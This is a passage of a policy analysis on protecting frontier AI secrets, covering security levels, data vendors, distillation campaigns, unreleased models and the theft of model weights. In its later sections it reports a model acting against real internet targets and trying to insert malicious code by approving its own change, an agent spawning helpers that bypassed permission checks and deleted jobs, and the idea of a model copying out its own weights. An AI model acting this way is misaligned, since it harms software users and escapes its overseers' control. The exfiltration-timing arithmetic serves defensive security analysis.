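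The study illustrates the levels with a researcher who works on training data and needs to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the data. With no separation, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team for a summary. At level 3, someone with access to the recipe prepares a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her as the source of a leak. By level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary in a secure building, a security officer reviews it, and staff deliver it on removable media.

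The top two levels also restrict researchers' private lives. At level 4, employees must follow strict rules on foreign travel, report certain relationships and submit social media posts for review. They can work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and guards may screen them as they leave secure areas. At level 5, they can't work remotely, may have to live on site, and can't discuss their work outside approved places, even in private conversation.

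The highest level would also limit the most sensitive insights to people with one country's security clearance. In an American programme, this would exclude foreign nationals, which conflicts with Lohn's advice to attract and keep them. Some of these measures would need government help and take years to prepare, so a state could not introduce them quickly after a breakthrough.

Model weights are easier to confine than algorithmic insights. In RAND's weights study, security level 2 and above require developers to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops. Researchers can't confine an idea like this, because they have to discuss it, write it down and try it out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that anyone could isolate insights completely, so they rely on dividing them up so that no single person or break-in exposes everything. An organisation might reasonably choose level 4 for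 its weights and only level 2 for its insights. But weak protection for weights also puts insights at risk, since the weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

The experts disagreed about whether algorithmic insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption caused by the strictest security measures. Several with a background in ordinary cybersecurity questioned the value of soundproofed and shielded rooms, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential. Few disputed the need for security or its cost.

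Aschenbrenner thinks secrecy is worth slower research. He argues that a 10% slowdown might hurt one laboratory in competition with others, but that the country would be better off with research at 90% of its speed than with all of it stolen. Whether he is right depends heavily on what the rival can do by itself. A 10% slowdown sets the leader back about 1.2 months each year, and the loss accumulates. If secrecy keeps each method exclusive for four months instead of two, the leader gains two months, but that gain does not accumulate. Against a rival that does its own research, the leader would be worse off within two years.

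If secrecy extends the life of each method from three months to twelve, the same slowdown would take more than seven years to cancel the gain. The slowdown also matters less if the rival mostly copies, because a slower leader gives the rival less to copy. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strongest for insights that rivals would struggle to find on their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how much each level would slow research, and levels 4 and 5 could slow it by far more than 10%.

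### When AI systems do the research

As AI systems take over more research, fewer people may need to know how a new method works. A laboratory could give the details only to a group of AI agents and a few supervisors. In the simple model above, that reduces $n$ and so makes leaks less likely. The laboratory can also record everything the agents read and write. As Scher notes, monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people the same way.

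But Scher thinks automation can also hurt secrecy, because AI systems are trivially easy to copy. A thief who copies an AI researcher could run as many copies as the available chips allow, whereas a human researcher who changes sides takes one person's knowledge and can work in only one place. The risks are also less independent than the simple model assumes, because a weakness that lets an outsider extract secrets from one copy of an AI system is present in all the others.

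Automation may also weaken the protection that comes from practised know-how. Lohn observes that organisations are writing down more of what their staff know so that AI agents can use it. A thief could then copy knowledge that once existed only in engineers' heads. The training pipeline described earlier would be much easier to use if the stolen files included instructions that let an AI agent run it.

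Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase might show restricted material to someone who isn't allowed to see it. Their second level already restricts the use of secret insights as training data, and their fourth bans AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own machines. That ban would hamper a laboratory whose researchers depend on such tools, unless it can run a good enough model itself.

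Aschenbrenner's greatest fear in 2024 was that China would steal the weights of an AI system capable of automating AI research. China would get the methods the system had learned and could run copies of it to apply them. Once such a system existed, protecting algorithmic insights would depend much more on protecting its weight file, which is easier to confine than a conversation but would be a much greater loss if stolen.

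A rival with its own AI researchers might not need to steal anything. If they made independent discovery three times as fast, the rival would find in four months a method that would otherwise have taken it a year, however well the leader guarded it. The rival would still need chips to test the ideas, especially at large scale, so a leader with far more compute could keep some of its advantage even after its methods had spread.

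## Training data, and what a released model's answers give away

A rival with chips and good methods still needs material to train on, and the leading developers say little about theirs. According to the newsletter article *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, OpenAI trained its GPT-5.6 models on public web data, data that it licensed from partners, data from its users and material from human trainers. It gave no further details. Developers also use practice tasks for AI agents and text that models have written, which makes five main kinds:

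| Kind | Who holds it | Size | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Anyone can collect it | Tens of trillions of tokens | The sources, but not what the developer kept |
| Licensed and private collections | The developer and its partners | Rarely disclosed | Partners know what they supplied |
| Expert-written and graded examples | The developer and often a vendor | Small files, but hours of work per example | Job adverts and vendors' revenue show that the work is going on |
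| Practice tasks for agents | The developer and often a vendor | About 2,000 tasks in one published case | Vendors advertise them and may sell similar ones to others |
| Material generated by models | Whoever ran the model | Up to millions of answers or more | Almost nothing, if the developer used its own model |

Public text is by far the bulkiest kind of training data. At about four bytes per token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens would fill about 130 terabytes, very roughly a hundred times the size of the model's weight file. A thief would have little reason to copy all of this text, since anyone can collect the same web pages, and the valuable part is the developer's choice of which pages to keep.

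Expert-written data takes much more work. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who joined a project at the American data vendor Mercor. Several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then checked it. A computer can test whether a program runs, but it has no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. With a good list, a developer can grade a model's attempts at these too.

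The resulting files are small but expensive. A million examples of 2,000 words each would take up about 12 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an investigation of China's data companies, reports prices of up to 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of how a user behaved in an app. A full record of someone doing a work task can cost around 10,000 yuan.

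Practice tasks put an AI agent in a simulated workplace and score what it does there. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* describes a test in which Mercor trained one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on 1,928 such tasks. The model's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%. Mercor sells this kind of data and ran the test itself, and the test tasks may have resembled the training tasks. But the result suggests that a data set far too small for outsiders to notice can make a visible difference.

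Training data generated by a developer's own model is the easiest kind to hide, because no vendor or freelancer has to know about it. DeepSeek used such data when it merged its expert models into one. Generating the text takes chips, but an outsider can't tell this use of them from the developer's other computing.

### The data set and the recipe

The recipe for a data set includes the rules for selecting material, the instructions for the people who write and grade it, and the tests of whether the data helped. Microsoft AI (2026) calls its version a "hill-climbing machine", a single process that combines data pipelines, practice environments, rewards and tests.

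A recipe behaves like any other algorithmic insight. It is compact, and a rival that learns it can use it again for every later model. A data set loses its value sooner, especially if it consists of practice tasks. In common forms of trial-and-error training, a model attempts the same task several times and learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts. If each attempt scores 1 or 0 and the model succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of the scores is

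$$p(1-p),$$

which is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. A rival that steals tasks its model can already solve gains almost nothing from them. With the recipe, it could make harder ones.

A thief also has to find out which data are good. 硅星人Pro reports that Chinese developers tested data they had bought and found some of it so disordered that they blacklisted the suppliers. Even well-known public data can be poor. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and 59% of the 138 problems checked had substantial faults. A developer's records of what worked and what didn't might therefore be more useful to a rival than the data.

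### Vendors that serve several laboratories

Much expert data passes through vendors that work for competing developers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build general-purpose models. These figures come from a financial document that reached the press, so outsiders know roughly how large the trade is even though they can't see the data.

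Mercor does withhold some information from its workers. Katya's managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and didn't explain what the project was for. This hides the customer's name fairly well, but workers can still tell from the questions which skills somebody is trying to improve. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. At the leak rate invented earlier for laboratory staff, 0.1% per person per year, they would produce 30 leaks a year, though each would reveal only a fragment.

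A rival can also buy data from the same vendors. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to an EconoTimes summary of reporting by Forbes. Forbes got the figure second-hand from two entrepreneurs, who attributed it to executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The newsletter ChinaTalk named nine American vendors in connection with work for Chinese laboratories, and said data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

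Mercor's Chinese business seems to be small. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) puts it at about 2% of revenue in the second quarter. Its chief executive has since put it below 1% and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Even 2% would be only about $25 million a year, a twentieth of the reported $500 million. Either other vendors sell far more to China than Mercor, or that total is too high. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

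These sales can pass on part of a lead without any breach of security, because vendors may adapt an environment for a new buyer or offer a standard data set to several. Forbes reported that ready-made data may also save Chinese laboratories time on testing training approaches. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) adds that training data reflects the priorities of the laboratory that ordered it, and so shows where American capabilities are heading. The argument is reasonable, though Fenkell writes for Scale AI, a competitor of Mercor's that refuses to sell to Chinese laboratories and so has a commercial interest in it.

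Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants vendors with American government contracts to stop helping Chinese companies on the Pentagon's list of military-linked firms. That would remove one source of help, but China also has a growing data industry. 硅星人Pro reports that UniPat, a Chinese vendor less than a year old, was in talks in September to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

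### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the infected versions were online for only about 40 minutes. Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected, and a gang called Lapsus$ later claimed to have taken about four terabytes of its data.

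The worry for Mercor's customers was that the thieves might have obtained their selection criteria, labelling instructions and training strategies. It is unclear whether they did. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, describes reports about customers' data sets and secret projects as unconfirmed. According to The Next Web, the stolen material consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. This adds up to slightly more than the four terabytes claimed, leaving little room for large data sets. But criteria, instructions and strategies could fit in a few megabytes of messages, and the samples that Lapsus$ published appeared to include messages from Mercor's internal chat system.

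Workers' computers were another possible source. Mercor had required Katya to install monitoring software, and the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists computer screenshots among the exposed material. A screenshot of a contractor's screen may well show the customer's task.

Meta stopped working with Mercor and had not returned by late July. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor was by then in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion. Perhaps its customers found that they had lost little, or had few other suppliers of that size. In either case, even a laboratory with excellent security depended on a vendor's choice of free software.

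### How distillation works

A rival that can query a finished model can get useful training data from its answers, without approaching the developer or its vendors. This is called distillation: a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's outputs. Developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

The rival chooses a skill, such as fixing software, and prepares thousands of varied prompts. It sends them to the teacher and keeps the good answers, which it can identify by running the code, for example. It then trains the student to predict each of these answers one token at a time. This training uses the same loss as pretraining, but on the teacher's worked answers instead of ordinary web pages.

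A company distilling its own model can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to all possible next tokens, while an outside customer usually sees only the token the teacher produced.

The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task, and the student learns from the scores. A third use of the teacher is writing new practice tasks. In each case, the rival pays for answers that replace work it would otherwise need experts, vendors or its own researchers to do.

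### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' capabilities, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. The main allegation, as summarised in FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, is that DeepSeek employees got around OpenAI's restrictions by reaching its models through intermediaries and unauthorised resellers.

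OpenAI made a weaker claim about other Chinese companies and universities. It said that they were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for distillation, but not that they had trained on the answers (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, 2026).

Anthropic gave numbers eleven days later. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

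| Company | Exchanges, more than | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |

The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy business customer could easily reach. Anthropic says the pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns, with large numbers of similar prompts about the same few skills, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and matched details of the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff.

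Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step, which would produce worked examples for training a reasoning model. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic could see the traffic directly, so its account is good evidence that someone collected answers on a large scale, but Anthropic has not published records that would let outsiders check who did it. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to requests for comment on OpenAI's memo, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

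### How much distillation explains

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much better the student models became. If the average answer had 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Distillation on this scale can't replace pretraining, but it could replace a great deal of curated data. Mercor's test suggests that even a couple of thousand good tasks can matter.

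Anthropic argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its later policy paper, *2028* (2026), cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation as a shortcut instead of investing in their own data pipelines. This explanation of Chinese success supports the company's campaign for tighter export controls on chips.

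Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to the same House committee, points out that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones. Mahmood thinks copying would naturally produce such a steady gap, and independent innovation would be very unlikely to. But Chinese laboratories can also follow American ones by reading published research, imitating products and buying from the same data vendors, which would produce a steady gap too. 硅星人Pro notes that the boom in Chinese data companies came about half a year after the one in Silicon Valley, close to the gap between the models. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

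According to EconoTimes, the research firm SemiAnalysis has a different explanation for two of the models. It believes that the American vendor Surge AI sold practice environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a major role in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Both explanations could be true, since a developer can train on purchased tasks and have an American model grade the attempts. The reported spending of $500 million a year makes it hard to believe that Chinese laboratories rely on distillation alone.

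Both sides of this dispute could accept that distillation also has limits, because the student model learns mainly the skills that the rival thought to ask about. According to ASIS International's summary, a White House memo from April 2026 warned that distilled models may appear comparable on select benchmarks. CAISI's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fit that warning, since the model came much closer to the frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report than on CAISI's own. But a developer that trained for well-known tests without copying anyone would get the same result.

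Distillation also doesn't reveal how the teacher's makers produced its abilities, so the rival has to collect more answers whenever a better model comes out, as MiniMax did. The rival needs chips too, both to train the student and to build a good base model for it to start from. Distillation therefore helps a capable follower stay close behind more than it helps it take the lead.

### Selling answers or holding a model back

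Every answer a company sells can be used as a training example, and a buyer can keep it permanently. The company can make large-scale collection slower and more expensive by checking customers' identities, looking for coordinated accounts and sharing what it finds with competitors. Anthropic does all three. But when it bans an account, resellers replace it, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Making answers useless for training would probably also make them less useful to paying customers.

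The surest defence is to delay the release. Suppose that a developer keeps a new model to itself for $h$ months, that a rival needs $s$ months after release to distil a model as good, and that the rival would need $r$ months to get there without distillation. The lead is then

$$\min(h + s, \; r).$$

If $s$ is 6 and $r$ is 12, holding the model back for three months extends the lead from six months to nine. Holding it back for more than six months adds nothing further, because the rival catches up on its own after 12 months. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a distilled copy can be as good as the original, so it probably overstates the benefit of a delay. Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories has a good estimate of $r$. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but only by stopping both distillation and China's illicit access to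 chips.

A developer can also release a model to only a few users. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to find security flaws. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Limiting access made it much harder to collect the model's answers in bulk, but it didn't conceal the advance. A Chinese security analyst compared the model to a fully automatic Gatling gun.

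Governments can also limit access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by foreign employees inside the United States. In an August letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) questioned the order's process, transparency and strategic effect. Such an order can't recover answers that a rival has already saved, and it can keep a laboratory's own foreign researchers from using the model they work on. Mahmood, who considers such staff a security risk, cites a 2022 estimate that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China.

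A developer that holds a model back loses sales, which help to pay for the next generation of chips, and data from users, which OpenAI lists among the sources for GPT-5.6. Customers abroad may turn to Chinese models instead. Anthropic treats adoption at home and distribution abroad as separate parts of the competition with China, so a state could extend its technical lead by holding models back but do worse in both. The choice would be easier for a government programme that didn't need the revenue, and it could also switch the chips that had been serving customers to research.

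A commercial developer might compromise by selling a smaller model and keeping its best one for internal research. Rivals could then distil only the weaker model, and the company would still earn income from customers. However, it would risk a competitor releasing something better, and it would have to protect a model that the public did not know existed.

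## Whether model weights can be kept unseen and unstolen

Leading developers already keep powerful models that the public knows little or nothing about. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) notes that a new model normally spends months inside the company before release, while staff test and refine it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics contest and was still months from release.

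A finished weight file changes nothing about the building that holds it, so outsiders can learn that the file exists only through a leak or some visible effect of the model's work.

### How unreleased models come to light

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős proposed that the maximum number of pairs grows only barely faster than $n$. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for a fixed $\delta$ above zero, and a mathematician at Princeton then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

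Mathematicians had worked on the problem for nearly 80 years, so publishing the proof meant explaining where it came from. OpenAI also disclosed, without having to, that the model was a general-purpose reasoner, not a system built for mathematics, and published a shortened version of the model's reasoning. A rival could now be fairly sure that OpenAI had an unreleased model with unusual reasoning ability, though it didn't know the model's size or how OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI could have kept all this secret by not publishing the proof, but then it would have received no credit for it.

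Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model in its risk report of 14 August, which described a "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, says the report covers February to July, so staff had probably been using Model 2 for some weeks before the public heard of it. Outsiders learned about the model only because Anthropic publishes such reports.

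Companies can also reveal a model by mistake. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies, reports that a badly configured publishing system exposed information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2026, before the company meant to announce it. A month earlier, Anthropic had published an inventory of its models stating that no internal model was more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model. That was presumably true at the time, but a rival that relied on it would have been wrong about Anthropic's internal models within weeks.

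### Why using a model tends to reveal it

The Erdős proof is an example of a wider problem with keeping a model secret. A model is valuable for what it does, and other people can see the effects of much of what it does.

If a state uses a secret model to find flaws in its own country's software, for example, the software's makers have to issue patches. Lohn warns that attackers can work backwards from a patch to the flaw, then attack anyone who is slow to install the patch. A sudden increase in patches for old flaws would also suggest that somebody had a much better tool for finding them. The state could instead save the flaws for its own spying, which would attract less attention, but its own systems would stay vulnerable and its victims might eventually discover the intrusions.

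A model with internet access may also act in ways nobody asked for. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, after removing their usual safeguards and giving them access to the live internet. The blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that ten of the runs led to 19 separate actions against real targets, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, using a second account to approve its own change. Mythos 5 was already publicly known, but a secret model that behaved this way could reveal its existence.

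Research inside the company is probably the easiest use to hide. If a model writes code, generates training data and helps to design its successor, outsiders see only that later products are better, which could have many causes. The weakness is the number of people involved. Suppose that 3,000 employees use the model and each has a 0.1% chance per year of revealing it, the rate invented earlier for leaks of methods. The chance that it stays secret for three months is

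$$e^{-3000 \times 0.001 \times 0.25} \approx 47\%.$$

With 30 users, it would be above 99%, but the developer would get much less work out of the model.

An unreleased model's capabilities should be easier to conceal than its existence. Lohn argued in April 2026 that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do, because Anthropic didn't let the public try it. This is a little too strong, since Anthropic's partners were using Mythos and the company had published some of the model's results. But a rival that can't run its own tests has to rely on what the developer chooses to report.

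Even the developer may not know very well what its best model can do. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, Axios reports. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that some internal models may never be fully evaluated, especially variants that staff make for safety research. A spy who read every document in the company might therefore get only a rough idea of its best model's abilities.

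### How long it takes to copy the file

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. A file of $M$ bytes, sent over a connection that carries $B$ bits per second, takes

$$t = \frac{8M}{B} \ \text{seconds}.$$

One terabyte is $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit per second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so the table also gives times for a file of three terabytes:

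| Speed of the outgoing connection | 1 TB | 3 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.8 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 278 days |

This is why several developers and researchers want to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A limit doesn't make copying impossible, but it gives the defenders time to notice. If they have a probability $p$ of detecting the transfer on any given day, a transfer that takes $T$ days goes unnoticed with probability

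$$(1-p)^T.$$

If a thief had a 2% chance of being detected each day, a 13-minute transfer would almost certainly succeed, a 93-day transfer would succeed about 15% of the time, and a 278-day transfer less than 1% of the time. The 2% is invented, and the real figure depends on how closely anyone is watching. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) finds that compression considerably weakens limits on transfer speed, since it could cut the time a theft takes from months to days.

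The limit on outgoing data also has to leave room for the model's answers. A connection of 1 megabit per second carries 10.8 gigabytes a day, or about 2.7 billion tokens at four bytes each. Split among 5,000 employees, that is more than half a million tokens each, enough for most kinds of work. A public service sending 2,000 tokens a day to each of 100 million users would need 800 gigabytes a day, about 75 times what that connection can carry. A tight limit is therefore much more practical for an internal model than for one sold to the public.

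Network limits can't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the developer also has to control physical access to the machines.

### The origin of the five security levels

The five security levels used earlier to discuss algorithmic insights come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of what it would take to protect model weights from attackers of different strengths. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies.

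The study concentrated on weights because they result from everything a developer has spent on chips, data and methods, and because they are easier to defend than the rest. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) and leave with it, but nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. Few employees need to read the weights file, since most only need to send the model questions and get answers, and a system can allow that without letting anyone copy the weights.

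RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, cutting the number of people with access, and setting up programmes to catch disloyal insiders. It also recommended the harder step of keeping the weights encrypted while the chips are using them. It thought companies could do most of this within about a year.

RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the strongest states, and that developing the necessary defences might take about five years, or until roughly 2029. These defences include networks with no outside connection and special hardware that runs a model without revealing its weights. Banks and governments already use similar devices to guard encryption keys. But Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, explained in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that engineers know from decades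 of trial and error that someone can use an encryption key 100 million times without extracting it, while they have no such assurance about AI models.

Anthropic sorts the threats to its own weights into six groups: attacks on suppliers, buildings, cloud systems and employees' devices; attempts to turn limited access into wider access; and attempts to move the data out. A strong state can combine several of these in an operation lasting years. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that a model could itself act as a disloyal insider and try to copy its own weights out.

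### What developers say they meet

No leading developer claims to be safe from a determined state. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its ASL-3 protections were meant to stop most non-state attackers, such as criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not "sophisticated insiders" or states that can exploit unknown software flaws. Such insiders include anyone with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. According to the blogger, Anthropic repeated this in its August report and added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard.

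Anthropic lists ten of its measures, including limits on outgoing data, a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights, and a ban on software the company has not approved in advance. The public can't tell how well these work, because Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the August report without saying which six.

Other companies have published less. Delaney and Acharya found that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as "aligned with RAND SL2", the second of the five levels, meant to stop a lone professional with about $10,000. OpenAI's safety policy promises extra protection during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of danger, even if the company never releases it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes this promise as unusual and welcome, but its details as vague or missing.

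That essay places the leading companies at about level 3 in mid-2026, with parts of level 4 also in place. Level 3 is enough to stop a criminal syndicate or an ordinary insider. Anthropic's ban on unapproved software, for example, meets the level 4 standard, but its limit on outgoing data falls just short because the company enforces it in its network, while level 4 requires enforcement in hardware.

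This is one outsider's judgement from public documents, and there is little independent evidence to compare it with. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had seven experts grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators, none specifically about the security of weights. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. The panel complained that the companies' safety policies sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

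A critic has also disputed whether Anthropic meets even its own standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Amazon and Google, which run data centres that Anthropic uses, could take the weights of its Claude models without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business and reputation. That risk makes theft by the companies themselves unlikely, but it would not deter a foreign spy employed at one of them, so a developer's security partly depends on how well its cloud companies vet their staff.

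### What the known breaches show

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model. The closest cases are leaks. RAND says that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by 2024, and cites reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Other breaches exposed information or access but not weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details about how the company's researchers design models. Delaney and Acharya report that in July 2025 an American government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

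In the most relevant case, in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection system to get a key that let them query Mythos Preview. They had access for about two weeks. Anthropic says that it cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and that nobody reached the weights.

Access of this kind is far less valuable than a copy of the weights. The contractors could query the model and save its answers, which would allow some distillation, but Anthropic could end their access at any time, whereas it could not have taken back a copied file. The case does show that someone can use a model without permission for two weeks before its owner notices.

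Another incident suggests that a developer might not notice if someone copied its weights. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started helpers that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's monitoring covered neither the employee nor the helpers, so staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Copying weights would leave nothing missing, so a theft could go unnoticed. Anthropic has since blocked this way of skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee who uses sensitive clusters.

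The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that there have been none, because a competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace and would have good reason to keep quiet about the theft.

Security may also become harder to maintain. Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it rents computing power from more companies, some less careful than others. It also expects attackers using better AI to improve faster than defenders. Its roadmap sets a goal of July 2027 for a long list of security improvements, and the company is exploring more unusual ideas in case the world's best-resourced attackers target it.

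### What a thief can do with the weights

A stolen model works immediately, and RAND names only two things the thief still needs: the architecture, which may be possible to work out from the structure of the weights, and chips to run the model. Running a model is cheap compared with training it. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for the price of the training.

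A thief may also get a more dangerous model than the one the developer sells. Anthropic's public Fable 5 and restricted Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 comes with more filters to block harmful requests. Those filters are separate from the weight file, so anyone who stole the file could run the model without them.

A thief needs only a few chips to run one copy of a stolen model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight H100s each can hold a one-terabyte model. Together they draw only about 20 kW, far too little to notice from outside. The number of users or AI agents the thief can serve grows with the number of chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents to serve its customers. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have about 1% of that capacity.

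Epoch AI estimates that China as a whole had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, slightly more than OpenAI had. If the Chinese government had stolen OpenAI's best model and taken over all these chips, it could have run about as many copies as OpenAI could. But companies across China were using the chips for other work, and taking them over would have been hard to hide.

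A thief could avoid that problem by presenting the model as its own, but the owner might recognise it. Brown and colleagues tested hidden marks in the weights that let a developer identify a stolen copy, and found that the marks took few resources to add and were fairly hard to remove. A thief who fears exposure would have to use the model in secret, and would face all the limits on secret use described above.

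The weights don't include the training data, the software that produced them or the experience of the people who ran it. A thief can train the stolen model further, for instance on its own military documents, but to build a better one from scratch it would still need whichever of these it lacked. The theft may help with that indirectly. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that China could use stolen internal models to generate training data, speed up its own research and make smaller models that need fewer chips.

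It is unclear how badly China wants the weights. Lohn thinks its motives are mixed, because its companies compete mainly by offering cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. China also distrusts foreign models, with some reason, since researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger, which a thief can't easily check for. But Lohn thinks the case for theft is getting stronger as the best American models become useful for attacking computer systems.

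### How fast a stolen model loses its value

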